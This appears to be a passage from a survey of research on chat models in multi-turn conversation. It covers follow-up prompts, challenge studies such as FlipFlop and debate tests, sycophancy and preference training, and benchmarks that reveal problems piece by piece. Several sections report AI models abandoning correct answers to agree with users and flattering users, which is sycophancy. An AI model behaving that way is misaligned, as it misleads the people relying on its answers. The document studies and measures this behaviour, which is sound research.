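Bang and colleagues used follow-up requests to improve ChatGPT's responses. They had it summarize 50 chats from SAMSum, then added "Please make the summary shorter". The new summaries scored 7.99 points higher on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, and 1.64 points higher on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words.

Deleting words can raise ROUGE without making a summary more informative. If a summary of $a$ words shares $m$ words with a reference of $b$ words, its ROUGE-1 score in F1 form is

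$$\frac{2m}{a+b}$$

A 37-word summary that shares ten words with a 20-word reference has a ROUGE score of 0.35. If the summary is cut to 20 words and still shares nine, its score rises to 0.45. But length can't fully explain the improvement, because Qin and colleagues also got shorter summaries by setting a limit in a single prompt, and their ROUGE score fell slightly. The two groups used different versions of ChatGPT and different samples, so this is only weak evidence that a second turn works better than a length limit.

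Bang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct its own translations, using only 30 sentences for each of six languages. Some translations became partly or fully correct. For languages with little training text, scores on ChrF++, a measure of overlap in characters and words, rose by about 2%.

They also had ChatGPT draw 50 national flags by writing code, and asked it to fix any errors they saw. It drew 4% of the flags without errors on the first attempt, 12% after one round of corrections and 24% after two. A person pointed out the errors, which gave ChatGPT new information, so the result doesn't show how much extra turns help on their own.

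### Conversation or smaller steps

The gain in ChatIE could come from the conversation or just from the smaller steps. Some of the 60-point gain on DuIE2.0 may also come from extra information in the second-stage question, which included the types that belong to the chosen relation. The single prompt listed relations, subject types and object types separately, which allows 12 × 4 × 5 = 240 combinations.

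A fair test would put the same information about types in every condition and compare three ways of asking:

| Condition | What the model sees when it fills in a relation |
|---|---|
| One prompt that asks for both steps in order | Its own list of relations, earlier in the same response |
| Separate requests | The sentence and the chosen relation, copied into a new prompt |
| Conversation | All the earlier questions and answers |

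Wei and colleagues compared a conversation only with a single prompt that did not ask for steps. If separate requests did as well as the conversation, the smaller steps would explain the gain. If a single prompt that asked for the steps also did as well, even separate questions would be unnecessary.

They also tried other models, and InstructGPT, which had no dialogue training, gained the most. Its F1 score rose from 9.8 to 29.3, while Llama2-7b-chat's rose from 6.7 to 10.2. This suggests that smaller steps matter more than chat tuning for extraction. In the flag experiment, however, InstructGPT did not improve much when Bang and colleagues put earlier drawings into its prompt. Dialogue training may matter more when a model has to revise its own work than when it answers a series of nearly independent questions.

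A current reasoning model can list the relations for itself before it answers, so planned questions probably help it less than they helped ChatGPT.

### "Are you sure?"

In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave a model a classification task and then challenged its answer. If the model's reply to the challenge neither confirmed nor changed the label, they asked for a final answer. Their paper, *Are You Sure?*, covers 67,640 conversations across ten models, seven tasks and five challenges. They excluded any model-task combination whose initial accuracy was less than five points above chance.

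On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy. The table shows four of the models. Each final accuracy is the model's initial accuracy on the tasks included minus its average loss.

| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.4% | 30.3% | 88.4% | 82.0% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 9.7% | 12.5% | 79.2% | 73.7% |
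| Gemini Pro | 40.9% | 52.1% | 74.3% | 52.7% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 71.4% | 77.4% | 42.3% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from just over 70% to just over 50%. Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, yet every model became less accurate. Let $a$ be the initial accuracy, $c$ the share of right answers that a model changes, $w$ the share of wrong answers that it changes, and $k$ the chance that a changed wrong answer becomes right. The change in accuracy is then

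$$(1-a)\,w\,k-a\,c$$

An accurate model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. At 88.4% accuracy, GPT-4 would have to change wrong answers at least 7.6 times as often as right ones to keep its accuracy from falling, but it changed them only 2.9 times as often.

The wording of the challenge also had a large effect. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 27.3% of answers and lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while saying "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57.3% and lowered accuracy by 22.9 points. When the user disagreed and also claimed a Ph.D. in linguistics, the effect was smaller than with disagreement alone (47.0% and 17.9 points), so open disagreement seems to have mattered more than the user's credentials.

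### Defending a correct answer in a debate

*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (Wang, Yue and Sun, 2023) challenged ChatGPT with arguments rather than a question like "Are you sure?", which gives no reason to doubt an answer. The test used only questions ChatGPT had answered correctly. A second copy of ChatGPT played the user and was given a wrong solution, and the two copies tried to agree on an answer. They debated each question twice, with a different copy presenting its solution first each time. The tested copy failed if it agreed to a wrong answer.

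On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, ChatGPT failed at least one of the two debates on 41.6% of questions. Across all the benchmarks, this figure ranged from 22.8% to 95.9%. Counting a question as failed after a single failed debate makes the rate look high. ChatGPT failed 24.1% of the individual GSM8K debates, and both debates on only 6.7% of questions.

Uncertainty about the original answer explains little of these failures. ChatGPT still failed at least one debate on 35.1% of the GSM8K problems that it solved correctly in all nine extra attempts. Wang and colleagues also asked it to judge the user's solution before the debate, and it later failed on 37.4% of the GSM8K problems where it had rejected that solution. Chat models are more confident in an answer that appears in their own turn, as the previous section described, but this evidently didn't stop ChatGPT from giving answers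 up.

The researchers read 30 of the failed GSM8K debates. In half of them, ChatGPT simply apologized and accepted the user's claim. The researchers suspect that its training included many conversations in which a person pointed out a real mistake and the desired response was an apology. A model that can't identify why its answer was wrong could learn from these conversations to apologize whenever someone objects.

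### Why preference training could reward agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. Preference training could cause this if people choose responses that agree with them, because the reward model then learns to score agreement highly and reinforcement learning makes agreement more common.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 pairs of responses that Anthropic had used for preference training. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

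$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. If A has more of a feature with a weight of 0.24 and the responses are otherwise equal, A has a 56% chance of being preferred. The largest effects were about this size. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also tended to prefer truthful responses.

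Sharma and colleagues also used 266 common misconceptions to test the preference model (also called a reward model) from Claude 2's training. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

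Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses made a model less likely to adopt the user's wrong answers. But some kinds of sycophancy, including praise for work the user liked, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preference data can therefore reward agreement in some situations without rewarding flattery in general.

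### Base models under challenge

Two studies from late 2026 tested models at successive stages of training and seem to disagree about base models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) challenged correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with rebuttals written by GPT-5.5. The rebuttals had four levels of increasing force, the last of which cited a source. The table shows how often each model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

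| Model family | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The base models gave in to challenges most often, and preference training increased the rate only for OLMo 3. On two other tests, of agreement with the user's opinions and of excessive validation, instruction tuning raised scores in all three families, and preference training usually changed them little. This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause. Human preferences could still be partly responsible, because instruction-tuning data often contain responses from other chat models, which may have learned to agree through their own preference training.

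Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that base models largely kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every chat-tuned version gave up right answers more often than its base model. The choice of models can't fully explain why the two studies conflict, since both include Tülu 3 and the Llama 3.1 base model it came from.

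The kind of challenge probably explains more. When Yao and colleagues also put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, every base model moved towards the named option. A claim from a professor moved base models more than one from an unreliable source. A base model may therefore follow a detailed rebuttal because it contains a claim, but ignore a bare objection. Chat tuning seems to teach the model to treat an objection as a reason to change its answer.

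Yao and colleagues separate how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. If $p_0$ and $p$ are the probabilities before and after the claim, they define

$$\text{gap}_0=\log\frac{p_0(\text{own answer})}{p_0(\text{named answer})},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\log\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{named answer})}$$

The model can switch to the named answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap in log probability. Suppose a base model assigns probability 0.45 to its own answer and 0.30 to the named one, a gap of 0.41, while a chat model assigns them 0.90 and 0.05, a gap of 2.89. A push of 1 would change the base model's answer, but a push of 2 would not change the chat model's. The chat model would look more resistant even though the claim shifted its gap twice as much.

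### Corrections and capitulations in current models

A model that changes its answer after a challenge may be correcting a mistake. SycEval, the 2025 benchmark from which Yang and colleagues took their rebuttals, originally reported a sycophancy rate of about 58%. According to *PARROT* (2025), most of those cases were changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

A model may also change its answer when it is simply asked again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore replayed each conversation with and without the challenge, asking the model to answer again in both versions. They measured the effect of the challenge as the difference between the two rates of changed answers. The rate without a challenge reached 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on long arithmetic problems, and an ordinary flip rate would have counted those changes as sycophancy.

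They tested eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in about 760,000 replays. The table shows how much more often the models changed their verdicts on 240 short moral cases when given one of two challenges. One message asserted the opposite verdict fairly confidently, and the other mildly questioned the answer without offering an alternative.

| Model | Opposite verdict asserted | Answer questioned |
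|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Models' responses to "Are you sure?" were almost unrelated to their responses when the user asserted the opposite verdict, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdict when the user asserted the opposite one, even on cases where its own answers varied. So some current models can resist this kind of pressure, but a ranking based on "Are you sure?" may not hold for users who state an opinion.

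Huang and Zhang used arithmetic to separate corrections from capitulations, because they did not treat the consensus labels of the moral cases as right answers. After the mild question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 points. It often redid the calculation. Its replies contained visible working 15% of the time without a challenge, and 70% to 91% of the time under four of the six politely worded challenges. At least 84.6% of the replies with working ended with the correct answer.

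Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in when the user asserted the opposite answer. It switched in 98% of its replies without visible working, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. A single flip rate would combine both kinds of switch, although abandoning a wrong answer makes the model more accurate and abandoning a right one makes it less accurate. Nine of the eleven models ran with little or no reasoning before they answered, so they might recalculate more often if given time to reason.

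Training can make models harder to sway. Laban and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on artificial FlipFlop conversations and reduced its loss of accuracy by 60%. But a model that never changed its answer would lose no accuracy and also never accept a valid correction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this side effect. Tests of such training therefore need to include challenges to wrong answers as well as right ones.

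## Benchmark problems revealed piece by piece over a conversation

Users often start with an underspecified request and supply the missing information later. Researchers can imitate this by revealing an ordinary benchmark problem over several turns. Because the content stays the same, this is a good test of whether a model's behaviour on a single complete prompt is representative of its behaviour in real use.

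In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025, revised 2026), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested 15 chat models on six tasks in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. In 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task, the model scored lower when it received the problem in pieces than when it received the whole problem at once.

### One problem in three forms

In one of the problems, from GSM8K, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. That is eight an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The table shows the three forms in which a model could receive this problem.

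| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full | The original problem in one message |
| Concatenated | Five reworded pieces of the problem, as a list in one message |
| Piece by piece | First, a question about how long Jay will need. Then, one per turn: the fight is with his sister, he makes 20 an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes |

The concatenated condition, which gives the model all the pieces in one list, is the control. A language model split and reworded the problems, which might have removed a detail or made them harder to understand. If a model does well with the list, the pieces contain enough information, and any further loss must come from spreading them over a conversation. Laban and colleagues dropped problems for which performance with the list was less than 80% of performance with the original, and checked the rest by hand.

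The snowball problem also shows why this is difficult. After the fourth piece, a model can divide 60 by 20 and answer three hours. The problem seems complete at that point, so even a careful model might answer and then have to change its answer when a later piece adds that the snowballs melt.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces, chose which one to reveal next, and reworded it slightly to fit the conversation. If the tested model asked how many snowballs Jay needed, for instance, the simulated user could give that number next. Nobody told the tested model that more details would follow. A program scored each answer, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. The best answer counted, so the model could have several attempts in a conversation, compared with one when it received the full problem at once.

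### From 90 to 65, or 39% lower

The table shows the average score for each task, calculated from the published results for all 15 models (13 for summaries). The first four tasks have right and wrong answers. For captions and summaries, the score measures quality on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
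| Function calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| School mathematics | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Captions for tables | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

In their introduction, Laban and colleagues describe a fall from about 90 points to 65, which is 25 points or 28% of the starting score. Their headline figure is an average drop of 39%. For that figure, they divided each model's piece-by-piece score $P_k^{\text{pieces}}$ on task $k$ by its full score, then averaged over the model's $K$ tasks:

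$$\text{drop}=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{P_k^{\text{pieces}}}{P_k^{\text{full}}}$$

Averaging this over the 15 models gives 39%. The calculation weights low-scoring and high-scoring tasks equally. For example, GPT-4.1's 13-point loss on summaries was half of its score, while its 21-point loss in mathematics was a drop of only 23%. The published scores reproduce the 39% but not the 90 and 65. The averages fall from 84 to 49 for the four tasks with right and wrong answers, and from 66 to 39 for all six. The 39% is therefore the better figure to quote, and "90 to 65" is at most a rough illustration.

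Models kept an average of 95% of their full score when they received the pieces as a list, so rewording explains little of the overall drop. It matters more for Python functions, where it accounts for 6.5 of the 21.4 points lost.

More capable models did not lose a smaller share of their scores. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B both kept about 62% of the scores they got when given each problem all at once. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 kept 64% and 61%, so extra reasoning did not prevent the drop either.

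Spreading a task over several turns does not always lower scores. In a separate test, Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate ten German sentences into English, giving them two sentences per turn. Neither model did worse than when it received the whole text at once. Unlike a new fact in the snowball problem, which changes the whole answer, a new sentence doesn't change the translation of earlier ones. Most of the planned questions for information extraction could likewise be answered separately.

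### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer solve certain problems, or that it solves them only some of the time. To separate these, Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. For the set of ten scores $S$ on one problem, they define

$$\text{aptitude}=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad \text{unreliability}=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

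and average both over all the problems. Aptitude is close to the model's best result, and unreliability is the distance between a good run and a bad one. Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten runs. The scores are four zeros and six hundreds, so the 90th percentile is 100, the 10th is 0, and both measures equal 100. The table compares two invented models, each tested on ten problems.

| Results on ten problems | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
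|---|---|---|---|
| Solves six problems in every run and four in none | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Solves three problems in six of ten runs, six problems in seven of ten runs, and one in none | 60 | 90 | 90 |

When the models received problems in pieces, their average aptitude fell by about 15%, from 76 to 65 points. Unreliability rose by 112%, from 24 to 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly become less reliable in conversation. They call this getting "lost in conversation", because a model that takes a wrong turn usually doesn't recover.

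That conclusion depends partly on how aptitude and unreliability are calculated. With the usual method of interpolating percentiles, any problem that a model solves in two to eight of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If the chance of success fell from 95% to 60% on every problem, aptitude would hardly change, but unreliability would jump from about 12 to 96. Much of the rise in unreliability may therefore just reflect the lower average. Like a base model's success within many attempts, the small loss of aptitude still shows that the models could solve most of the problems at least occasionally.

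Dividing a problem into only two pieces made GPT-4o less reliable. Laban and colleagues divided each of 31 complex instructions into between one and eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight.

Making sampling less random reduced unreliability much more for complete prompts than for conversations. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability on full problems from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversations, unreliability was still about 30 points when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Commercial models don't always give the same output at this setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

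### Early answers and long replies

Laban and colleagues blame four behaviours. Models answer before they have enough information. They rely too much on their own earlier wrong answers. They give too much weight to the first and last turns and neglect those in the middle. They write long replies full of assumptions, which they may later confuse with what the user asked for.

The evidence for the first behaviour comes from the code and mathematics tasks. Models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This doesn't prove that waiting causes better answers, because models may wait more often on some problems than on others. A correct answer also ends the conversation, so if the researchers measured progress against the number of turns that took place, every successful first attempt would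 count as late.

By the end of a conversation, answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same kind of task given in one message, which suggests that models add to their earlier solutions instead of starting again. However, only conversations that have not yet produced a correct answer reach a fifth or sixth attempt, and these may involve harder problems that need longer answers.

A better test is to repeat the pieces the user has already given. Laban and colleagues did this with two models on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers. The user either repeated all the pieces in an extra final message or repeated all the earlier pieces in every message.

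| Model | Full | Concatenated | Piece by piece | Restated at the end | Restated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Restating the problem in a final message recovered about half of the loss. That message contained everything in the concatenated prompt, but scores were still 14 to 18 points lower than with the concatenated prompt. The obvious difference is that the final message came after a conversation that included the model's wrong answers. It also correctly stated that the earlier solutions were incorrect, which the concatenated prompt did not.

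This remedy is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. Warning models that details would arrive over several turns raised scores by only about 1%. Laban and colleagues instead advise users to ask the model to collect everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation.

### A replication in September 2026

The models in the original experiment date from 2025 or earlier. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with five models, including two newer ones, on 627 instructions from the same six tasks. The table shows how far each model's average score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

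| Model | Fall from full to piece by piece |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .137 |
| Grok 4.5 | .164 |
| GPT-4o | .193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | .211 |
| Qwen3-14B | .224 |

The gap is smaller for the newer models, but it remains. Grok 4.5 scored highest on full problems but did not have the smallest gap, so a benchmark score does not reliably predict how well a model performs in conversation. OpenAI has stronger models than Luna, and these results don't show how large their gap is.

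The two experiments aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues scored only the final reply, whereas Laban and colleagues counted the best answer at any point. The newer method is stricter, because a model gets no credit for a right answer that it later changes. Yet GPT-4o lost 19 points in the newer experiment and 28 in the original, so other differences between the set-ups must matter too. One is that Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.

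They also limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, which could cut off long code and leaves little room for a model that reasons at length. If models write longer answers in conversations, as Laban and colleagues found, the limit would affect conversations more than full prompts and make the gap look larger.

### Replacing the model's earlier replies

Li and colleagues then tested directly whether a model's own replies cause the problem. In 2,973 finished conversations, they kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. The average score rose from .550 to .577.

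That increase of .027 is only about a seventh of the average gap between full and piece-by-piece scores, so most of the loss remained when the model could no longer see its earlier answers. This supports Laban and colleagues' explanation less strongly than the experiment with restated problems does, but the small average combines large effects in both directions. Scores on function calls rose by .223, while scores on code fell by .133. A draft function probably contains useful work even when it has a mistake, but a wrong function call may be easier to rewrite from scratch. DeepSeek V3.2 lost .149 on average, while the other four models improved.

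The same pattern appears in individual conversations. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the replacement fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Always deleting old replies would therefore raise the average but make some right answers wrong.

In a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was .068, compared with .069 with a single "Acknowledged", so shorter conversations do not explain the improvement.

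The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the final score, although most replacements changed nothing. A reply's position in the conversation was a poor predictor of whether replacing it mattered. Some of the improvements are probably due to chance, since the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and compared each result with the original failure rather than with a rerun of the unedited conversation. When they ran 60 of the most influential replacements twice more, only 72% had the same kind of effect all three times.

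### Training on one reply at a time

Chat tuning may encourage early answers because labellers in standard RLHF judge each response on its own. If someone asks how long Jay will need, for example, a labeller might have to choose between a plausible estimate and a question about how many snowballs he wants. The labeller never sees the rest of the conversation, where the estimate might cause confusion that the question might have prevented. If labellers tend to prefer the estimate, the model learns to guess instead of asking.

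Two groups of researchers favour this view. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, attribute premature answers partly to training that rewards only the next reply. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, regard guessing as a reasonable response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasive replies. Many users would also rather have a rough answer than a list of questions. But neither group tested the explanation by training models with different rewards, so it is plausible but unproven.

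### Users who don't object

Liu and colleagues put much of the blame on the simulated user's behavior. Suppose the model assumes that Jay wants 100 snowballs and answers accordingly. A real person would probably object, but the simulated user may just add that Jay makes 20 an hour, and the model can take the lack of an objection as agreement. Laban and colleagues rarely saw simulated users correct the model.

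To help models interpret such messages, Liu and colleagues put a second language model between the user and the tested model to rewrite the conversation so far as one complete request. This second model follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with successful prompts, using five examples from each task. One rule is that users who haven't approved a solution are not satisfied with it. The table gives averages over the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. The full score for GPT-5.2 is the mean of its four task scores, because the paper's printed average, 92.7, doesn't match them.

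| Model | Full | Piece by piece | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

Rewriting recovered about 60% of the loss for each model. For GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary summary of the conversation raised the score only to 54.7, and a system that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues infer that the models retain the details but misinterpret what the user wants done with them.

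They also argue that larger models can't close the gap, because users leave out information that no model can recover. This is true early in a conversation, when nobody could know how many snowballs Jay wants. By the last turn, however, the user has supplied every piece, so missing information can't explain a wrong final answer. Models do well with the concatenated prompt, which contains no more information than the conversation.

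The improvement from rewriting doesn't show that the simulated user is at fault either. The rewriting model is told to collect what the user said and ignore the assistant's replies, so the tested model receives something close to the concatenated prompt, without its own wrong answers. This would help whether the model had misread the user's silence or relied too much on its earlier work. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the conversation the same and vary only whether the user objects to wrong assumptions.

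Laban and colleagues expect the simulation to underestimate the problem, since real people misunderstand terms, give up, or never mention an important detail. Liu and colleagues' argument is a reason to expect it to overestimate the problem, because real people can also object to a mistake. Only experiments with people can show which effect is larger.

### Rewording and document search

In some systems, rewording the question does much more harm than it did in the original experiment. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. They turned 750 questions that require several facts into conversations, then tested ten models with seven search methods and without any search, simulating 1.5 million conversations in total.

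They use the concatenated condition to divide the loss into two parts:

$$P^{\text{full}}-P^{\text{pieces}}=\big(P^{\text{full}}-P^{\text{concatenated}}\big)+\big(P^{\text{concatenated}}-P^{\text{pieces}}\big)$$

The first part is the effect of rewording, and the second is the effect of spreading the pieces over several turns. The table shows F1 scores, which here measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. A negative number means the score went up. The search used all the user's messages so far.

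| Search method | Full score | Lost by rewording | Lost by spreading over turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense search, which compares meanings | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG, which first extracts names from the question | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Averaged over the seven search methods, rewording lowered the score by 5.8 points, and spreading the pieces over turns then raised it by 0.6. A conversational phrase such as "that film" is a poor search term, so methods that use the user's words directly find fewer of the right passages. Later turns give these methods more chances to search and the model more chances to answer. The score again uses the model's best answer, so spreading the pieces over turns may be doing harm that the small average effect doesn't show.

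Even when the search had found every passage needed, both for the full question and during the conversation, answers in the conversation scored 11.6 points lower. This is direct evidence that some models had trouble using facts that arrived at different times. The size of the drop varied by model. With search, GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of 5.4 points, while Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7.

The rewording explanation therefore applies mainly when a search program has to interpret the user's words. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the models received all the necessary material, and the list of pieces worked almost as well as the original instructions. But even without search, rewording accounts for more than half of the loss on Handa and Azad's questions, so every study of this kind needs the concatenated control.

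### Teaching a model with its own answers

A model that solves a problem given in one message but fails when the same problem arrives in pieces could be trained on its own single-message answers. Chen and colleagues did this with five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using GSM8K problems that were not in the test.

Training started with instruction tuning on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail until it has all the pieces. GPT-4o-mini phrased these intermediate replies. The final answers were correct answers that the model being trained had itself given to prompts that joined all the pieces, so the training data contained no solutions from a stronger model.

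For the second stage, they used two copies of the model. The teacher, an unchanged copy, receives the concatenated prompt and writes an answer. The student receives the same pieces over several turns and writes its own intermediate replies. Training then compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each token of the teacher's answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{Y}}D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_t^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{student}}\big)$$

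The set $\mathcal{Y}$ contains the token positions in the answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Both copies' inputs contain all the facts by this point, so reducing the loss teaches the student to respond to a finished conversation as it would to a complete prompt.

The table gives accuracy on the mathematics test. The last column divides the piece-by-piece score after training by the original concatenated score.

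| Model | Concatenated, before | Piece by piece, before | Piece by piece, after | Share of single-message score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 93% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 94% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 92% |

Learning to wait accounted for only part of the improvement. Instruction tuning alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7 to 55.6. Adding the second stage raised it to 60.0 when the intermediate replies came from a fixed collection, and to 71.7 when the model wrote them itself. This suggests that a model needs practice answering after the kind of conversation it produces itself.

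The training lowered the smallest model's accuracy on concatenated prompts by 7.6 points. For the others, accuracy on both kinds of single message changed by at most 4.4 points. The improvement also carried over to other tasks after further training on only 45 to 201 examples. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 31.4 to 62.0 on database queries and from 45.0 to 84.9 on function calls. Some of this gain may come from learning the required answer format, since two models ended up scoring higher on function calls than they originally had with a single message.

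The test also favors a model that waits to answer. The simulated user always has another detail to give until the problem is complete, and never loses patience. In a real conversation, the user may have nothing to add and want an estimate. Chen and colleagues found that models became too reluctant to answer after the first stage, a problem the second stage was meant to correct. They also tried a simulated user who gives false values and corrects them later. The trained Llama 3.1 8B did about as well with this user as with a cooperative one, but this test was preliminary.

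### Ability and behaviour

These results are good evidence that the models could already do the mathematics. Chen and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones, and all final answers came from the models' own work. The training mainly changed when a model answered and how it used information from earlier turns. A score on complete prompts can therefore be a fair measure of mathematical ability but a poor predictor of performance in conversation.

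Using information that arrives gradually could itself count as an ability, one that these models lacked. Separating it from the ability to solve the problems is partly a matter of definition, but the distinction affects how developers should train the models. If the models couldn't solve the problems, they would need better training in mathematics. The results from *Found in Conversation* suggest that practice in conversations would help more, at least for models of this size.

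These studies don't show that chat tuning caused the failure. None of them compares a base model with the chat model built from it, and all five models that Chen and colleagues trained were already instruction-tuned. Chat tuning might have taught the models to answer too early, or it might have reduced a problem that was worse in the base models, which can lose track of a conversation for other reasons. Researchers could test this by giving the same conversations to OLMo 3 at each stage of its training, with a few example conversations added for the base model. They could then measure how much performance each version loses compared with the concatenated prompt.

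## Exam questions answered by people talking to a chatbot

Real people may forget a detail that a simulated user would have supplied, but they may also notice a mistake that a simulated user would have missed. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) studied both effects by giving people MMLU questions and a chatbot to discuss them with. It measured accuracy on the same questions for people alone, for the model alone, and for people who had talked to the model (the *joint accuracy* of person and model).

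### How the study worked

Each participant answered 12 questions on mathematics, physics or moral judgement, three alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, assigned at random. Participants earned 5 dollars, plus 10 cents for each right answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question, and the website stopped them from copying the question's text, but they could otherwise use the chatbot as they liked.

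In the *answer-first* condition, people answered each of the nine questions on their own before they consulted the chatbot. In the *direct-to-AI* condition, they could use it immediately. Answering first lets researchers see how the chatbot changes a person's answer, but someone who has already worked on a problem may ask the chatbot different questions about it.

The study used 396 questions that had passed two checks for errors. The published dataset has 7,336 conversations, including some from two pilot studies. The results below come only from the main study, for which the researchers recruited 650 people.

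They tested the models alone in two main ways, collecting 50 answers per question with each. The *letter-only* prompt required a single-letter answer and, in the version shown here, included five solved examples. The *free-text* prompt contained only the question and its options, so the model could reason before answering. GPT-4o then extracted the chosen option from each response.

### Accuracy alone and together

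The table gives the percentage of right answers.

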